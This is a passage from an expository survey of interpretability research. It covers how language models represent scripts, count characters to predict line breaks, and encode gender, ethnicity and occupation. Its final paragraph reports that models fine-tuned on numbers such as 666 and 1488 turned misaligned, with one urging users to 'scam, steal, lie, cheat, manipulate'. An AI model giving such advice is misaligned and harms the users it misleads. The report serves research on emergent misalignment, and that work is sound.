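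Two versions of a sentence can share most of their features but few of the ones that are selective for a language. If each version activates 100 features and 73 are shared, the similarity is 73 / 127, or 0.57. If only five of each version's features are selective for a language, and one of those is shared, the similarity between the selective features is 1 / 9, or 0.11. Both figures are close to the published ones, though those come from different models and languages.

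Serbian may also be an unusually favourable case, because both of its scripts are common in ordinary text. Even in Serbian, individual features can depend on script. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) found that features labelled with a meaning failed to activate on text with that meaning more often in Cyrillic than in Latin letters.

The two main studies also examine different stages of processing, with one identifying which units respond as a model reads a text and the other investigating what determines the script it writes in. Both found that scripts separate towards the end of the model. Gurgurov and colleagues found that average hidden states for the two scripts became less similar with depth, and the rise and fall in shared neurons in Llama 3.2 1B is consistent with this.

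It is still unclear whether models pass through a romanized form when they write Devanagari. If they do, some units for romanized Hindi should become active just before the Devanagari letters appear. Researchers could check this by running the conversion task and recording the activity of the units that Verma and colleagues identified. If those units stayed inactive, the romanized pieces in the logit lens would more likely reflect sound or the limits of the vocabulary.

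### English-like intermediate states

The preference for Latin letters resembles an earlier finding about English. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues found that Llama 2's intermediate layers favoured English words even when the model was working in other languages. Many people took this to mean that multilingual models think in English. More recent work suggests the effect depends on the model and on how researchers measure it.

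*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared several methods on up to 12 open models and 27 languages. In translation tasks that involved no English, Llama 2 7B often gave English words a high probability in its later layers. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 8B and weakest in Apertus 8B, which are both more multilingual than Llama 2.

The methods also disagreed about the same hidden states. The logit lens found more English than a method that checks which language's typical hidden states a given state most resembles. Both can be right, since a state can most resemble typical Turkish states and still give an English word under the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues note that there is no known correct answer to compare the methods with, and they did not intervene on the models.

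Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, paired translation prompts that had the same content, one that Gemma 3 4B handled well and one that it handled badly. They then patched the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one. When the successful prompt asked for English, patching at layer 15 or 16 of 34 switched the output to English. A hidden state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the patch transferred the output language and not the content.

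The content followed at layer 17. In a multiple-choice reading test, patching from a version of the question that the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Patching from an unrelated question left accuracy near chance. For target languages other than English, the choice was settled only around layer 24. Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order of stages.

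The prompts behind the first result specified English, so that result alone doesn't show that English is the default. The difference in timing between English and the other languages is better evidence. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in Qwen 3.5 2B, where steering from Chinese to English worked over a wider range of layers than steering from English to Chinese.

English and Latin letters usually go together, but the conversion task helps separate them. When the model was converting the Malayalam word for "tiger" to Devanagari, the logit lens showed pieces of *kaduva*, the Malayalam word in Latin letters, rather than the English word. A preference for Latin letters can therefore appear without any English words. This would still be a notational fingerprint, because Latin letters are connected to Malayalam and Hindi only through how people write and what text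 they put online.

### Training on another script from the start

Unlike these experiments, the one by Zhang and colleagues changed the script that models learned from. They trained models from scratch on the same documents in three forms: the original scripts, Latin letters and the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which writes words by their sounds. The documents covered English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam. For each form, they trained models with 467 million, 709 million and 1.03 billion parameters.

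They then fine-tuned the models on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference) and identifying what a user wants (intent). The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy out of 100, for the largest models. The new languages are Arabic, Bengali, Greek and French. The model in the last column was first trained on the original scripts and was given romanized text only during fine-tuning.

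| Task | Original scripts | IPA | Romanized | Romanized only in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, familiar languages | 79.7 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 70.4 |
| Intent, familiar languages | 82.9 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 64.0 |
| Inference, new languages | 68.1 | 69.2 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| Intent, new languages | 61.4 | 67.5 | 70.4 | 57.5 |

This is direct evidence that changing the notation changes what a model learns. The romanized models did best on average, even though their text came to only 33 billion tokens, versus 50 billion in the original scripts. The last column shows that a model's knowledge is partly tied to the script it learned from, since switching to Latin letters afterwards lowered scores on the familiar languages by 9 to 19 points. But romanized fine-tuning helped English-only GPT-2 models, which had little knowledge of other scripts to lose.

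The paper's results only partly support its claim that the advantage of romanization grows with model size. For inference, the lead over the original scripts grew from 1.6 to 6.3 points on new languages but shrank from 3.3 to 1.9 on familiar ones.

Shared tokens explain part of the benefit. Russian and Polish have almost no tokens in common in their own scripts, but many when both are written in Latin letters. Hindi and Urdu sound nearly the same, but romanization creates little overlap, probably because Urdu spelling usually omits short vowels and a program that works from the letters can't restore them. IPA transcriptions include the vowels and give this pair its highest overlap, but the IPA models performed only about as well as the romanized ones on Hindi and Urdu.

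But romanization also helped with English, which it leaves unchanged. The largest model's score for English inference rose from 84.1 to 86.7. This is likely because every tokenizer had 100,000 tokens, which must cover six writing systems when the text is in its original scripts. When the text is romanized, nearly all of them can go to words and word parts in Latin letters. Some of the gain from romanization may therefore come from the tokenizer instead of the script. Giving the original-script model a larger vocabulary would help separate the two effects.

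Zhang and colleagues measured performance and left the models' internal representations to future work. Their models would suit the entropy test well, especially for Hindi and Urdu. If script causes the separation, the two languages should share many more units in the IPA model than in the one trained on Devanagari and the Urdu script.

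## Line width and the counting of characters

Changing the line width of a text moves only its line breaks, whereas changing the script changes every token. Emails, source code, court rulings and scanned articles often have a maximum line width, such as 80 characters. A language model trained on such text has to predict where each line ends, although it receives no image of the page and its tokens aren't labeled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does this.

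They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones, at widths from 15 to 150 characters. One of their examples is the Gettysburg Address with lines of at most 40 characters. Its first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters, which leaves room for 6. A four-letter word such as "sons" would fit, because the word and the space before it would bring the line to 39. The actual next word, "fathers", would bring it to 42, so it starts the second line.

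A reader can work out the line width from the breaks, though the text never gives it. The first line has 34 characters and no room for "fathers", so the width is between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, which leaves 40 or 41. The fourth stops at 37 because adding "men" would have made 41, so the width must be 40. Haiku predicts the breaks with high probability by the third line, but Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how it combines evidence from the earlier lines.

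### From token lengths to a character count

Haiku's embeddings contain information about each token's length in characters. Attention heads in the first two layers use this to compute a running count of the characters in the line. For the first few tokens of a line, each of these heads attends mostly to the preceding line break, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch at different points, so together they indicate roughly how many tokens the line has so far. Multiplying by the typical token length of about four characters gives a first estimate of the character count, which the heads adjust for longer and shorter tokens.

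Suppose each word of "Four score and seven years ago our" is one token, including the space before it. Seven tokens of a typical four characters would make 28 characters. The tokens for "score", "seven" and "years" have six characters each, which adds 6 and gives 34. The model's own count is less exact, and after the second layer, probes for it still had a typical error of about five characters.

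Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation between these averages, and in the first three the averages formed a helix-like curve.

They then tested whether Haiku uses this curve. When they deleted the directions that contain it, Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed Haiku's internal count for a prompt with 50-character lines, where the last line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the average for 42 with the average for another count changed whether Haiku predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions that contain the curve.

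### Why the curve ripples

A linear probe recovers the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but as with the years, such a score doesn't require a straight line.

A straight line would make it hard to compare the count with the width. Attention heads compare vectors by their dot products. If the count $i$ and the width $k$ were both distances along one direction, their dot product would be $i \times k$. At 34 characters, this gives 1,360 for a 40-character line and 2,720 for an 80-character line, so the score would be higher for the line that is further from its end. On a circle, the dot product is

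$$(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)\cdot(\cos \omega k, \sin \omega k) = \cos \omega(i-k),$$

where $\omega$ is the angle per character. This is highest when the count equals the width, whatever the width is.

As in the network that adds modulo 113, though, one circle is not precise enough. With 150 counts spaced 2.4 degrees apart, even two that differ by ten have a similarity of 0.91. We can sharpen this by adding a circle that goes round twice over the same range and another that goes round three times. The three circles use six coordinates, and the average similarity of two counts that differ by $d$ is

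$$s(d) = \tfrac13\,(\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta), \qquad \theta = 2.4^\circ \times d .$$

The similarity between counts ten apart is now 0.63. The faster circles also make the curve ripple, so the similarity falls to −0.44 at a difference of 30 and then climbs back to 0 at 50. Haiku's count vectors show the same kind of rebound.

With 150 dimensions, the model could give each count its own direction and there would be no rebound, but it needs most of its dimensions for other things. The ripples result from a compromise between precision and the number of dimensions used. The three circles are a simplification, since they would place 150 next to 1, but waves of this kind describe Haiku's curve nearly as well as the best possible components do.

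Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, although the simulation used no text. Co-occurrence can also produce ripples, as it does for the months, so ripples alone are not evidence of a layout convention.

### Comparing the count with the width

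Haiku represents the line width at the line breaks, where the hidden state encodes the length of the line that just ended. These lengths lie on a curve much like the one for the character count.

An attention head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that key's position. Gurnee and colleagues describe "boundary heads," in which the query comes from the current character count and the key from the line width at the last break. The head's weights rotate the count and width curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues' probe directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 outside the head, but the best matches inside it were close to 1.

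In the circle example, rotating the count forward by $\varepsilon$ characters changes the dot product to $\cos \omega(i + \varepsilon - k)$, which is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. With $\varepsilon = 6$, the head responds most strongly at 34 characters on a 40-character line and at 74 on an 80-character line, without needing a separate rule for each width.

One such head isn't enough, because its output can be nearly the same at two distances, such as 5 and 17 characters from the end. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates all the distances that matter. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variation in this estimate of the remaining space. As before, deleting these dimensions mainly affected line-break prediction, and substituting another distance changed the prediction for the "aluminum" prompt.

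### Whether the next word fits

The model has to compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written. About nine-tenths of the way through the layers, Haiku represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next token along nearly perpendicular directions, which we can picture as the two axes of a graph. In the Gettysburg example, 6 characters remain, "sons" needs 5 including the space before it, and "founders" needs 9. The points (6, 5) and (6, 9) lie on opposite sides of the diagonal where the length needed equals the number of characters remaining, so one flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

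Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to averaged hidden states and tested it on real text. It separated places where a line should break from other places with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the hidden states hold the information in a form that is easy to read. They did not intervene on the boundary, and they say that the full decision must be more complicated, for example when the next word takes several tokens.

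Punctuation also takes up space. A five-letter word would fill the Gettysburg line exactly, but a comma after it would not fit.

The comparison between the space left on a line and the length of the next word seems to involve only the most likely word. If "sons" had a probability of 60% and "founders" 40%, and only "sons" fit on the line, an ideal predictor would give 40% to the line break. Gurnee and colleagues compared Haiku's predictions at the ends of lines with its predictions for the same text without breaks, and found no sign that it redistributes probability this way.

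Haiku also represents how much space a finished line left unused, which helps it predict what comes next. The first Gettysburg line ended with six characters to spare, so the next word must have at least six letters, because a shorter word and the space before it would have fitted.

### Character pairs that disrupt the count

The attention heads that count characters from one line break to the next sometimes attend to "@@" instead of a line break. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a program, "@@" marks the start of a section, and the text to be counted may begin there.

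When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line lengths, Haiku no longer predicted the line break. They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a break moderately from its original 0.79, but a few, including ">>", "}}" and "||", lowered it much more. Nearly all of these few occur in code or as separators. Pairs that received more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

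The errors therefore follow a second convention. A pair of characters that programmers use as a marker affects the count even in a sentence about metals, where it is not a marker.

### The same curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's hidden states, so tests on open models are important. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) measured how often several models predicted a line break where one belonged in web text wrapped at 150 characters.

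| Model | Breaks predicted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | 19.7% |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 36.1% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 63.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% |

The test doesn't penalize line breaks in the wrong places, so it can overrate a model that breaks lines too readily. Still, the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, did much worse than far smaller Pythia models. T-Tech attributes this to the training data, which is plausible because Pythia's training text includes a lot of code, email and court opinions, while GPT-2 learned from web pages.

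In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B, the average hidden states also followed a helix, with one turn about every 155 characters. This is close to the line width of 150, but the line width may not be the cause, because principal components of any smooth curve tend to show slow waves about as long as the range of values the researcher chose. Finding these components at one width and then measuring the length of a turn at another would show whether the curve adapts to the width.

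T-Tech did not run an intervention, but *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports one in Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting three directions at layer 5 sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while deleting three random directions had little or no effect.

They also trained a small set of added parameters to move the hidden states closer to a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. However, patching the improved helix back into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9. Improving the helix is therefore not enough by itself, and the training must also have changed something other than the helix.

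### Counting towards other limits

A similar mechanism works for limits other than line width. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) first asked Llama 3.1 70B for outputs such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in one layer responded more strongly as the end of the sentence approached.

The same heads tracked the lengths of random strings. The researchers gave the model two strings of equal length, 30, 40 or 50 characters, and had it predict where a third should end. They then replaced the hidden states at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The curves for length and position aligned inside the heads much as they do in Haiku.

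In ordinary text, the heads were also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. Dunefsky and colleagues chose these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so the examples only suggest that the model uses the heads there.

Counting towards a limit is thus not specific to page layout and would be useful under many conventions. People decide where the limit lies, that a line break marks it, and that characters are the unit. Printed books with letters of different widths fill a line by physical length, so two full lines can have different numbers of characters. Haiku's boundary heads aren't specific to one line width, since they work across the whole range tested. The width appears in the hidden states only after the model has read some lines.

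The character count reflects human notation, because a model would have little use for it if nobody wrapped text at a fixed number of characters. The difference between GPT-2 and Pythia fits this explanation, but those models differ in other ways too. A direct test would be to train two models on the same documents, formatted with lines of at most 60 characters for one model and exactly ten words for the other. The second model should develop a curve for the number of words in the line and a much weaker one for characters.

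Ordinary line breaks would not give either model enough to learn from. *Line-Coupled Language Model* (2026) found a median of ten lines per document in a sample of web text, but that count includes headings and whole paragraphs, whose ends don't depend on a character limit.

### Full stops and capital letters

Punctuation marks can also hold information about the words before them. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, accuracy stayed high when they set every hidden state to zero except those at full stops and question marks, and collapsed when they set only the punctuation states to zero. The same was true of one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

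Most of the effect in GPT-2 came from the question mark. It is the last token of the example, and if the model answers there, its later layers will depend on that position whatever character fills it. Patching the first full stop is a better test. At layer 4 of DeepSeek, patching in a full stop from another prompt made the model answer according to that prompt about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% in other layers. In Gemma, it had almost no effect. Some models therefore store some information about a sentence at its full stop, but without punctuation they might use another token.

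*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested how capital letters affect attention weights by changing only the case of the words that contained the answer to a question. In Qwen 2.5 7B, putting these words in capitals within lower-case text raised their share of attention by about 2 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Alternating capital and lower-case letters raised attention more, by 2.75 points, but lowered accuracy.

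All seven text models without a separate reasoning phase gave more attention to the altered words. Dillitzer and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer is not the cause, because the effect appears with several tokenizers. But capitals change the tokens in all of these models, so the comparison can't show whether the models learned to treat capitals as emphasis or are responding to rarer tokens. Comparing capitals with equally rare lower-case spellings would help to distinguish these explanations.

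## Social categories in model representations

Gender, ethnicity and occupation also leave structure in word vectors, and researchers measured it years before they found the circles of months. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair two concepts. Most people are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words than insects with pleasant words. In place of reaction times, Caliskan and colleagues used similarities between GloVe vectors trained on web text. For a word $w$ and two sets of words $A$ and $B$, the association is

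$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b),$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

In the word vectors, men's names were more strongly associated with career words, relative to family words, than women's names were. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. The vectors also reproduced people's preference for flowers over insects and reflected the actual shares of men and women in different careers. The same measurement picks up prejudices, harmless preferences and facts about employment, which can't be distinguished by geometry alone.

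### Word vectors for each decade

Employment records can help show how much of the gender association in word vectors reflects who actually held each job. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) compared word vectors with US census data in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*. They used vectors trained on Google News and nine sets trained by other researchers on books and other historical texts, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. They compared each occupation's distance from words such as "she" and "female" with its distance from the matching words for men.

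In the Google News vectors, this difference accounted for about half the variance in the relative share of women in the occupation in 2015 ($r^2$ = 0.50). The relationship was weaker in the historical vectors, where $r^2$ was as low as 0.12 in one decade, but it was fairly stable over time. A single line fitted to all the decades had an $r^2$ of 0.24, and adding a separate term for each decade raised it only to 0.30, so a given difference corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1910 as in 1990. As women's share of these occupations grew after 1950, the occupations moved towards the words for women.

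In every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to the words for men, so the vectors don't simply reflect who does which job. In a 2017 preprint of the study, Garg and colleagues also compared the vectors with ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. When they used the ratings and the census shares together to predict an occupation's position, only the ratings were a significant predictor. This suggests that the vectors follow people's ideas about a job more closely than its workforce, though the two are correlated and therefore hard to separate.

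The census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women appear younger than men across occupations in online media. If a model learns this age gap from text and images, the gap doesn't reflect the actual ages of workers.

The associations of adjectives also changed. In the preprint, words about intelligence became more associated with women after the 1960s, while words about appearance showed no clear trend. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but not among the top hundred in 1990. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910 but "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into any single word's rank, because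 the ranks are noisy.

The study identified ethnic groups by surname, so it could include only groups whose names set them apart in writing. It left out Black Americans because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans. For occupations, the match with the census was much weaker for Asian Americans ($r^2$ of 0.07) than for Hispanic Americans (0.28).

Other researchers have extended the method to more categories and languages. Jiang (2025), in *The Cultural Devaluation of Feminized Work*, traces the prestige of US occupations, which is closely related to class, and their association with gender from 1900 to 2019. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applies the association test to vectors from 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 collections of web text. The associations vary by country,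 so they are not a fixed product of the method. But the collections also differ in size and subject matter, so the cause of the variation is hard to establish.

### From counts to a position on a gender direction

Counts of neighbouring words are enough to give an occupation a position between "he" and "she". As with the months, suppose that the dot product of two embeddings matches the words' co-occurrence, this time measured as $\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$, which is close to the measure that Karkada and colleagues use. Take the difference between the embeddings of "she" and "he" as the gender direction. The position of an occupation $w$ along it is proportional to

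$$e(w)\cdot\bigl(e(\text{she}) - e(\text{he})\bigr) = \log\frac{P_{w,\text{she}}}{P_w P_{\text{she}}} - \log\frac{P_{w,\text{he}}}{P_w P_{\text{he}}} = \log\frac{N_{w,\text{she}}\,/\,N_{w,\text{he}}}{N_{\text{she}}\,/\,N_{\text{he}}} .$$

Here $N_{w,\text{she}}$ is how often "she" appears near the occupation, and $N_{\text{she}}$ is how often it appears overall. The occupation's frequency cancels out. The following example uses three occupations in a made-up collection of text where "he" is twice as common as "she".

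| Occupation | Times near "she" | Times near "he" | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 30 | 20 | 1.10 |
| Teacher | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Carpenter | 5 | 40 | −1.39 |

The ratio of "she" to "he" near "nurse" is 1.5, three times the overall ratio of 0.5, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. "Teacher" is at zero because "he" appears near it twice as often as "she", the same ratio as in the text overall. If "she" became as common as "he" in the rest of the text, "teacher" would move to −0.69 without any change in what people wrote about teachers.

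*Sexist textbooks* counts gendered words near occupations in 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, whether or not those words refer to the worker. The paper gives the example "he went to the doctor", which counts as a male word with "doctor" although the doctor could be a woman.

Real embeddings compress the co-occurrence table, so other words also affect a word's position. "Nurse" shares many neighbours with "midwife" and "mother", so setting its entries for "she" and "he" to zero would probably leave it on the female side. Similarly, the months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted the entries between them.

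Gender can also combine with other categories. Suppose that two attributes govern the co-occurrence of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", with $g = 1$ for the female words and −1 for the male ones, and $r = 1$ for the royal words and −1 for the others. If the co-occurrence of words $i$ and $j$ is $b\,g_ig_j + c\,r_ir_j$, where $b$ and $c$ are positive, then the embeddings

$$e(i) = \bigl(\sqrt{b}\,g_i,\ \sqrt{c}\,r_i\bigr)$$

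reproduce it exactly. The four words form a rectangle, and king − man + woman lands on queen. A 2025 paper by Korchinski and colleagues derives this familiar pattern from attributes that take separate values, such as gender. The months form a loop instead because the time of year varies continuously.

### Category trees

Occupations also form groups and subgroups. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain how co-occurrence can produce a tree of groups and subgroups. They measured the distance between words in WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". On average, co-occurrence fell by about 70% with each additional step between two words in the tree.

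A small case needs only four occupations. Suppose that each has a value of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other job in its field and 0.2 with the jobs in the other field. These are the values from the example with four seasons, but each season had two close neighbours and each job here has only one. The table of co-occurrences now has these eigenvectors:

| Nurse | Surgeon | Carpenter | Plumber | Eigenvalue |
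|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The strongest pattern after the constant one separates medicine from building, and the weaker ones separate the jobs within each field. Nava and Wyart prove that in a regular tree, the main pattern for a broad split is at least as strong as the main pattern for a finer one if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

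They found this order in word vectors for many small trees taken from WordNet, and also in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, a small open model. Unembeddings are the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. Their main example is a tree of organisms that splits first into plants and animals. Nava and Wyart conclude that this visible structure need not come from any mechanism in the model that is specific to hierarchies. Their conclusion is a reason not to infer from such a tree that the model reasons with the categories.

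Jobs in the same workforce can be grouped into different branches, depending on which words people use together. "Surgeon" is grouped with "nurse" in texts that mostly discuss jobs by field, but might be grouped with "judge" in texts that discuss them by rank. The first split would then separate high-status jobs from the rest.

### Rated meanings in language models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether language models' embeddings match the way people rate words. They used survey data from 1,750 people in the US who had rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. The analysis covers 301 words and 28 scales. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, calculated the difference between the two embeddings in each pair and averaged the differences to get a direction. A word's score on the scale is its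 cosine similarity with this direction.

In three open Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, so the ratings can be partly read from the embeddings. This is better evidence than a similar result from a trained probe, because the researchers didn't fit the directions to the ratings. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

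The scales also correlate with each other in the models much as they do in people's ratings. People who rate a thing as soft, for example, tend to rate it as kind. Psychologists have long found that three dimensions explain much of the variation in such ratings: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. In the models, three principal components explained 40% to 55% of the variance in the scores, compared with the 11% expected if all 28 scales were unrelated. The first component was again good versus bad, and the third roughly matched activity. The second was closer to a contrast between plain and vivid, such as bland versus savoury, than to one between weak and strong.

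Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the models use this structure by changing a word's embedding and asking the model about the word. They might move "winter" towards "beautiful" and ask whether the model associates winter more with "kind" or "cruel". Each shift was 35% of the length of the word's vector. If the beautiful–ugly and kind–cruel directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, this shift also moves "winter" towards "kind" by about 10.5% of the vector's length (0.35 × 0.3).

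As this geometry predicts, side effects on the answers were larger for scales whose directions were more closely aligned. For the most closely aligned pairs, the effect averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. Effects were smaller but still clear in the larger models.

This intervention shows that a word's position affects the model's answers, but the questions used the same pairs of opposites that had defined the directions. Moving "winter" towards "kind" makes its embedding more similar to the embedding of one of the two possible answers. The model could therefore be matching similar words without treating winter as any kinder. A stricter test would be to have the model write a story about winter and ask people to rate how kind the winter in it seems.

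The experiment is also only indirect evidence about social categories. The researchers had survey ratings on a liberal–conservative scale but dropped it because the ratings varied too much. A similar test for gender could shift "carpenter" along a gender direction and check whether the model then continues a story about a carpenter with "she". It could also check whether the shift makes the carpenter seem gentler or less skilled, which might happen if the gender direction overlaps with those traits.

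Work on social bias provides some evidence of such side effects. Kozlowski and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study in which Durmus and colleagues steered a model's internal features to reduce social biases and also changed features they had not targeted. When Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the vectors to reduce the overlaps between features, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, so some of the overlap carries information about what the words mean to people. Earlier work mostly treated these side effects as accidents of fitting many features into limited space.

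### Names and stereotyped phrases in prompts

Evidence on more recent models comes mainly from their answers. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) varied only the names in 211 short biographies. Nineteen models then judged the people on 39 traits, such as employability and intelligence, and gave about four million answers in total. The names shifted the judgements in line with racial stereotypes.

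Only the name changed, so it must have caused the average difference in the answers. The experiment doesn't show which part of the hidden state carried the effect, or whether names of the same group share a direction. It also used names whose vectors in a text-embedding model were especially typical of a group, and these may produce larger effects than most people's names would.

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models between May and July 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The researchers gave the models phrases that mentioned things such as dolls or action figures but not the writer's gender, and examined which gender the models attributed to the writer. Stereotyped answers were common, but the models differed widely. All of them must have learned from text that associates dolls with girls, so the differences suggest that later training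 or other design choices strongly affect whether a model's answers reflect the association. A model that gives a neutral answer may still have the association in its embeddings.

### Models trained on older text

Changing the training text would show more directly where such structure comes from. Garg and colleagues could do this with word vectors because other researchers had trained a separate set for each decade. Several groups have trained language models on text written before a chosen year.

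The 13-billion-parameter model talkie is the best suited to a comparison. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. They have released both models, the twin specifically for controlled comparisons (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*).

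Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, present TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text published between 1700 and 1913. They built its tokenizer from the same text so that modern vocabulary would not affect how it splits words. They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Comparing models in such a family could show how associations shift as later text is added, although each later model would presumably also learn from the older text. The vectors that Garg and colleagues used don't have this problem, because each set covers a single decade.

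So far, researchers have mostly measured these models' knowledge. Luo and colleagues gave several of them descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that the models gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs. Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable drop. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but commercial models did better when writing their own answers.

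Social categories have received less attention. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained small models on Polish text from before 1918 and gave them prompts that mentioned no social group. National, ethnic or religious groups appeared in 12.4% of the 349-million-parameter model's 2,577 continuations and in 12.8% of a smaller model's. The researchers judged prejudice by reading some of the larger model's continuations, because standard bias tests contain modern stereotypes in modern language. The same objection would apply to a gender or ethnicity direction built from a modern word list.

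Nobody appears to have published a study of how talkie, TypewriterLM or Ranke-4B represents social categories internally. One could start by computing a gender direction in both talkie and its twin, then comparing the positions of occupations along it with the census figures for 1930 and for recent years. One could then intervene on that direction to test whether it affects the pronouns each model writes.

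Several other differences would complicate the comparison. The older text consists of books, newspapers, patents and court cases, and computers transcribed much of it from scans, making many errors. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional computer transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The training data also includes some later text, since talkie has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. Any study of talkie's social categories should use the base version, because the conversational version was also trained using judgements and dialogues from recent Claude models.

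The world changed along with the text. If "lawyer" lies closer to "he" in talkie than in its twin, the reason could be that nearly all lawyers were men in 1930, or that people wrote about lawyers differently. Occupations whose gender balance has hardly changed would help separate these explanations. Carpenters were nearly all men in 1930 and still are, so a difference in the position of "carpenter" between the two models would more likely come from a change in how people write.

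## Moral categories in model representations

Some numbers have a moral meaning unrelated to their size. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned language models on numbers such as 666, which people associate with the devil, 911, which recalls the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and 1488, which combines two neo-Nazi codes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a model trained on these numbers answered "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate" when the researchers asked it how to make a quick buck.

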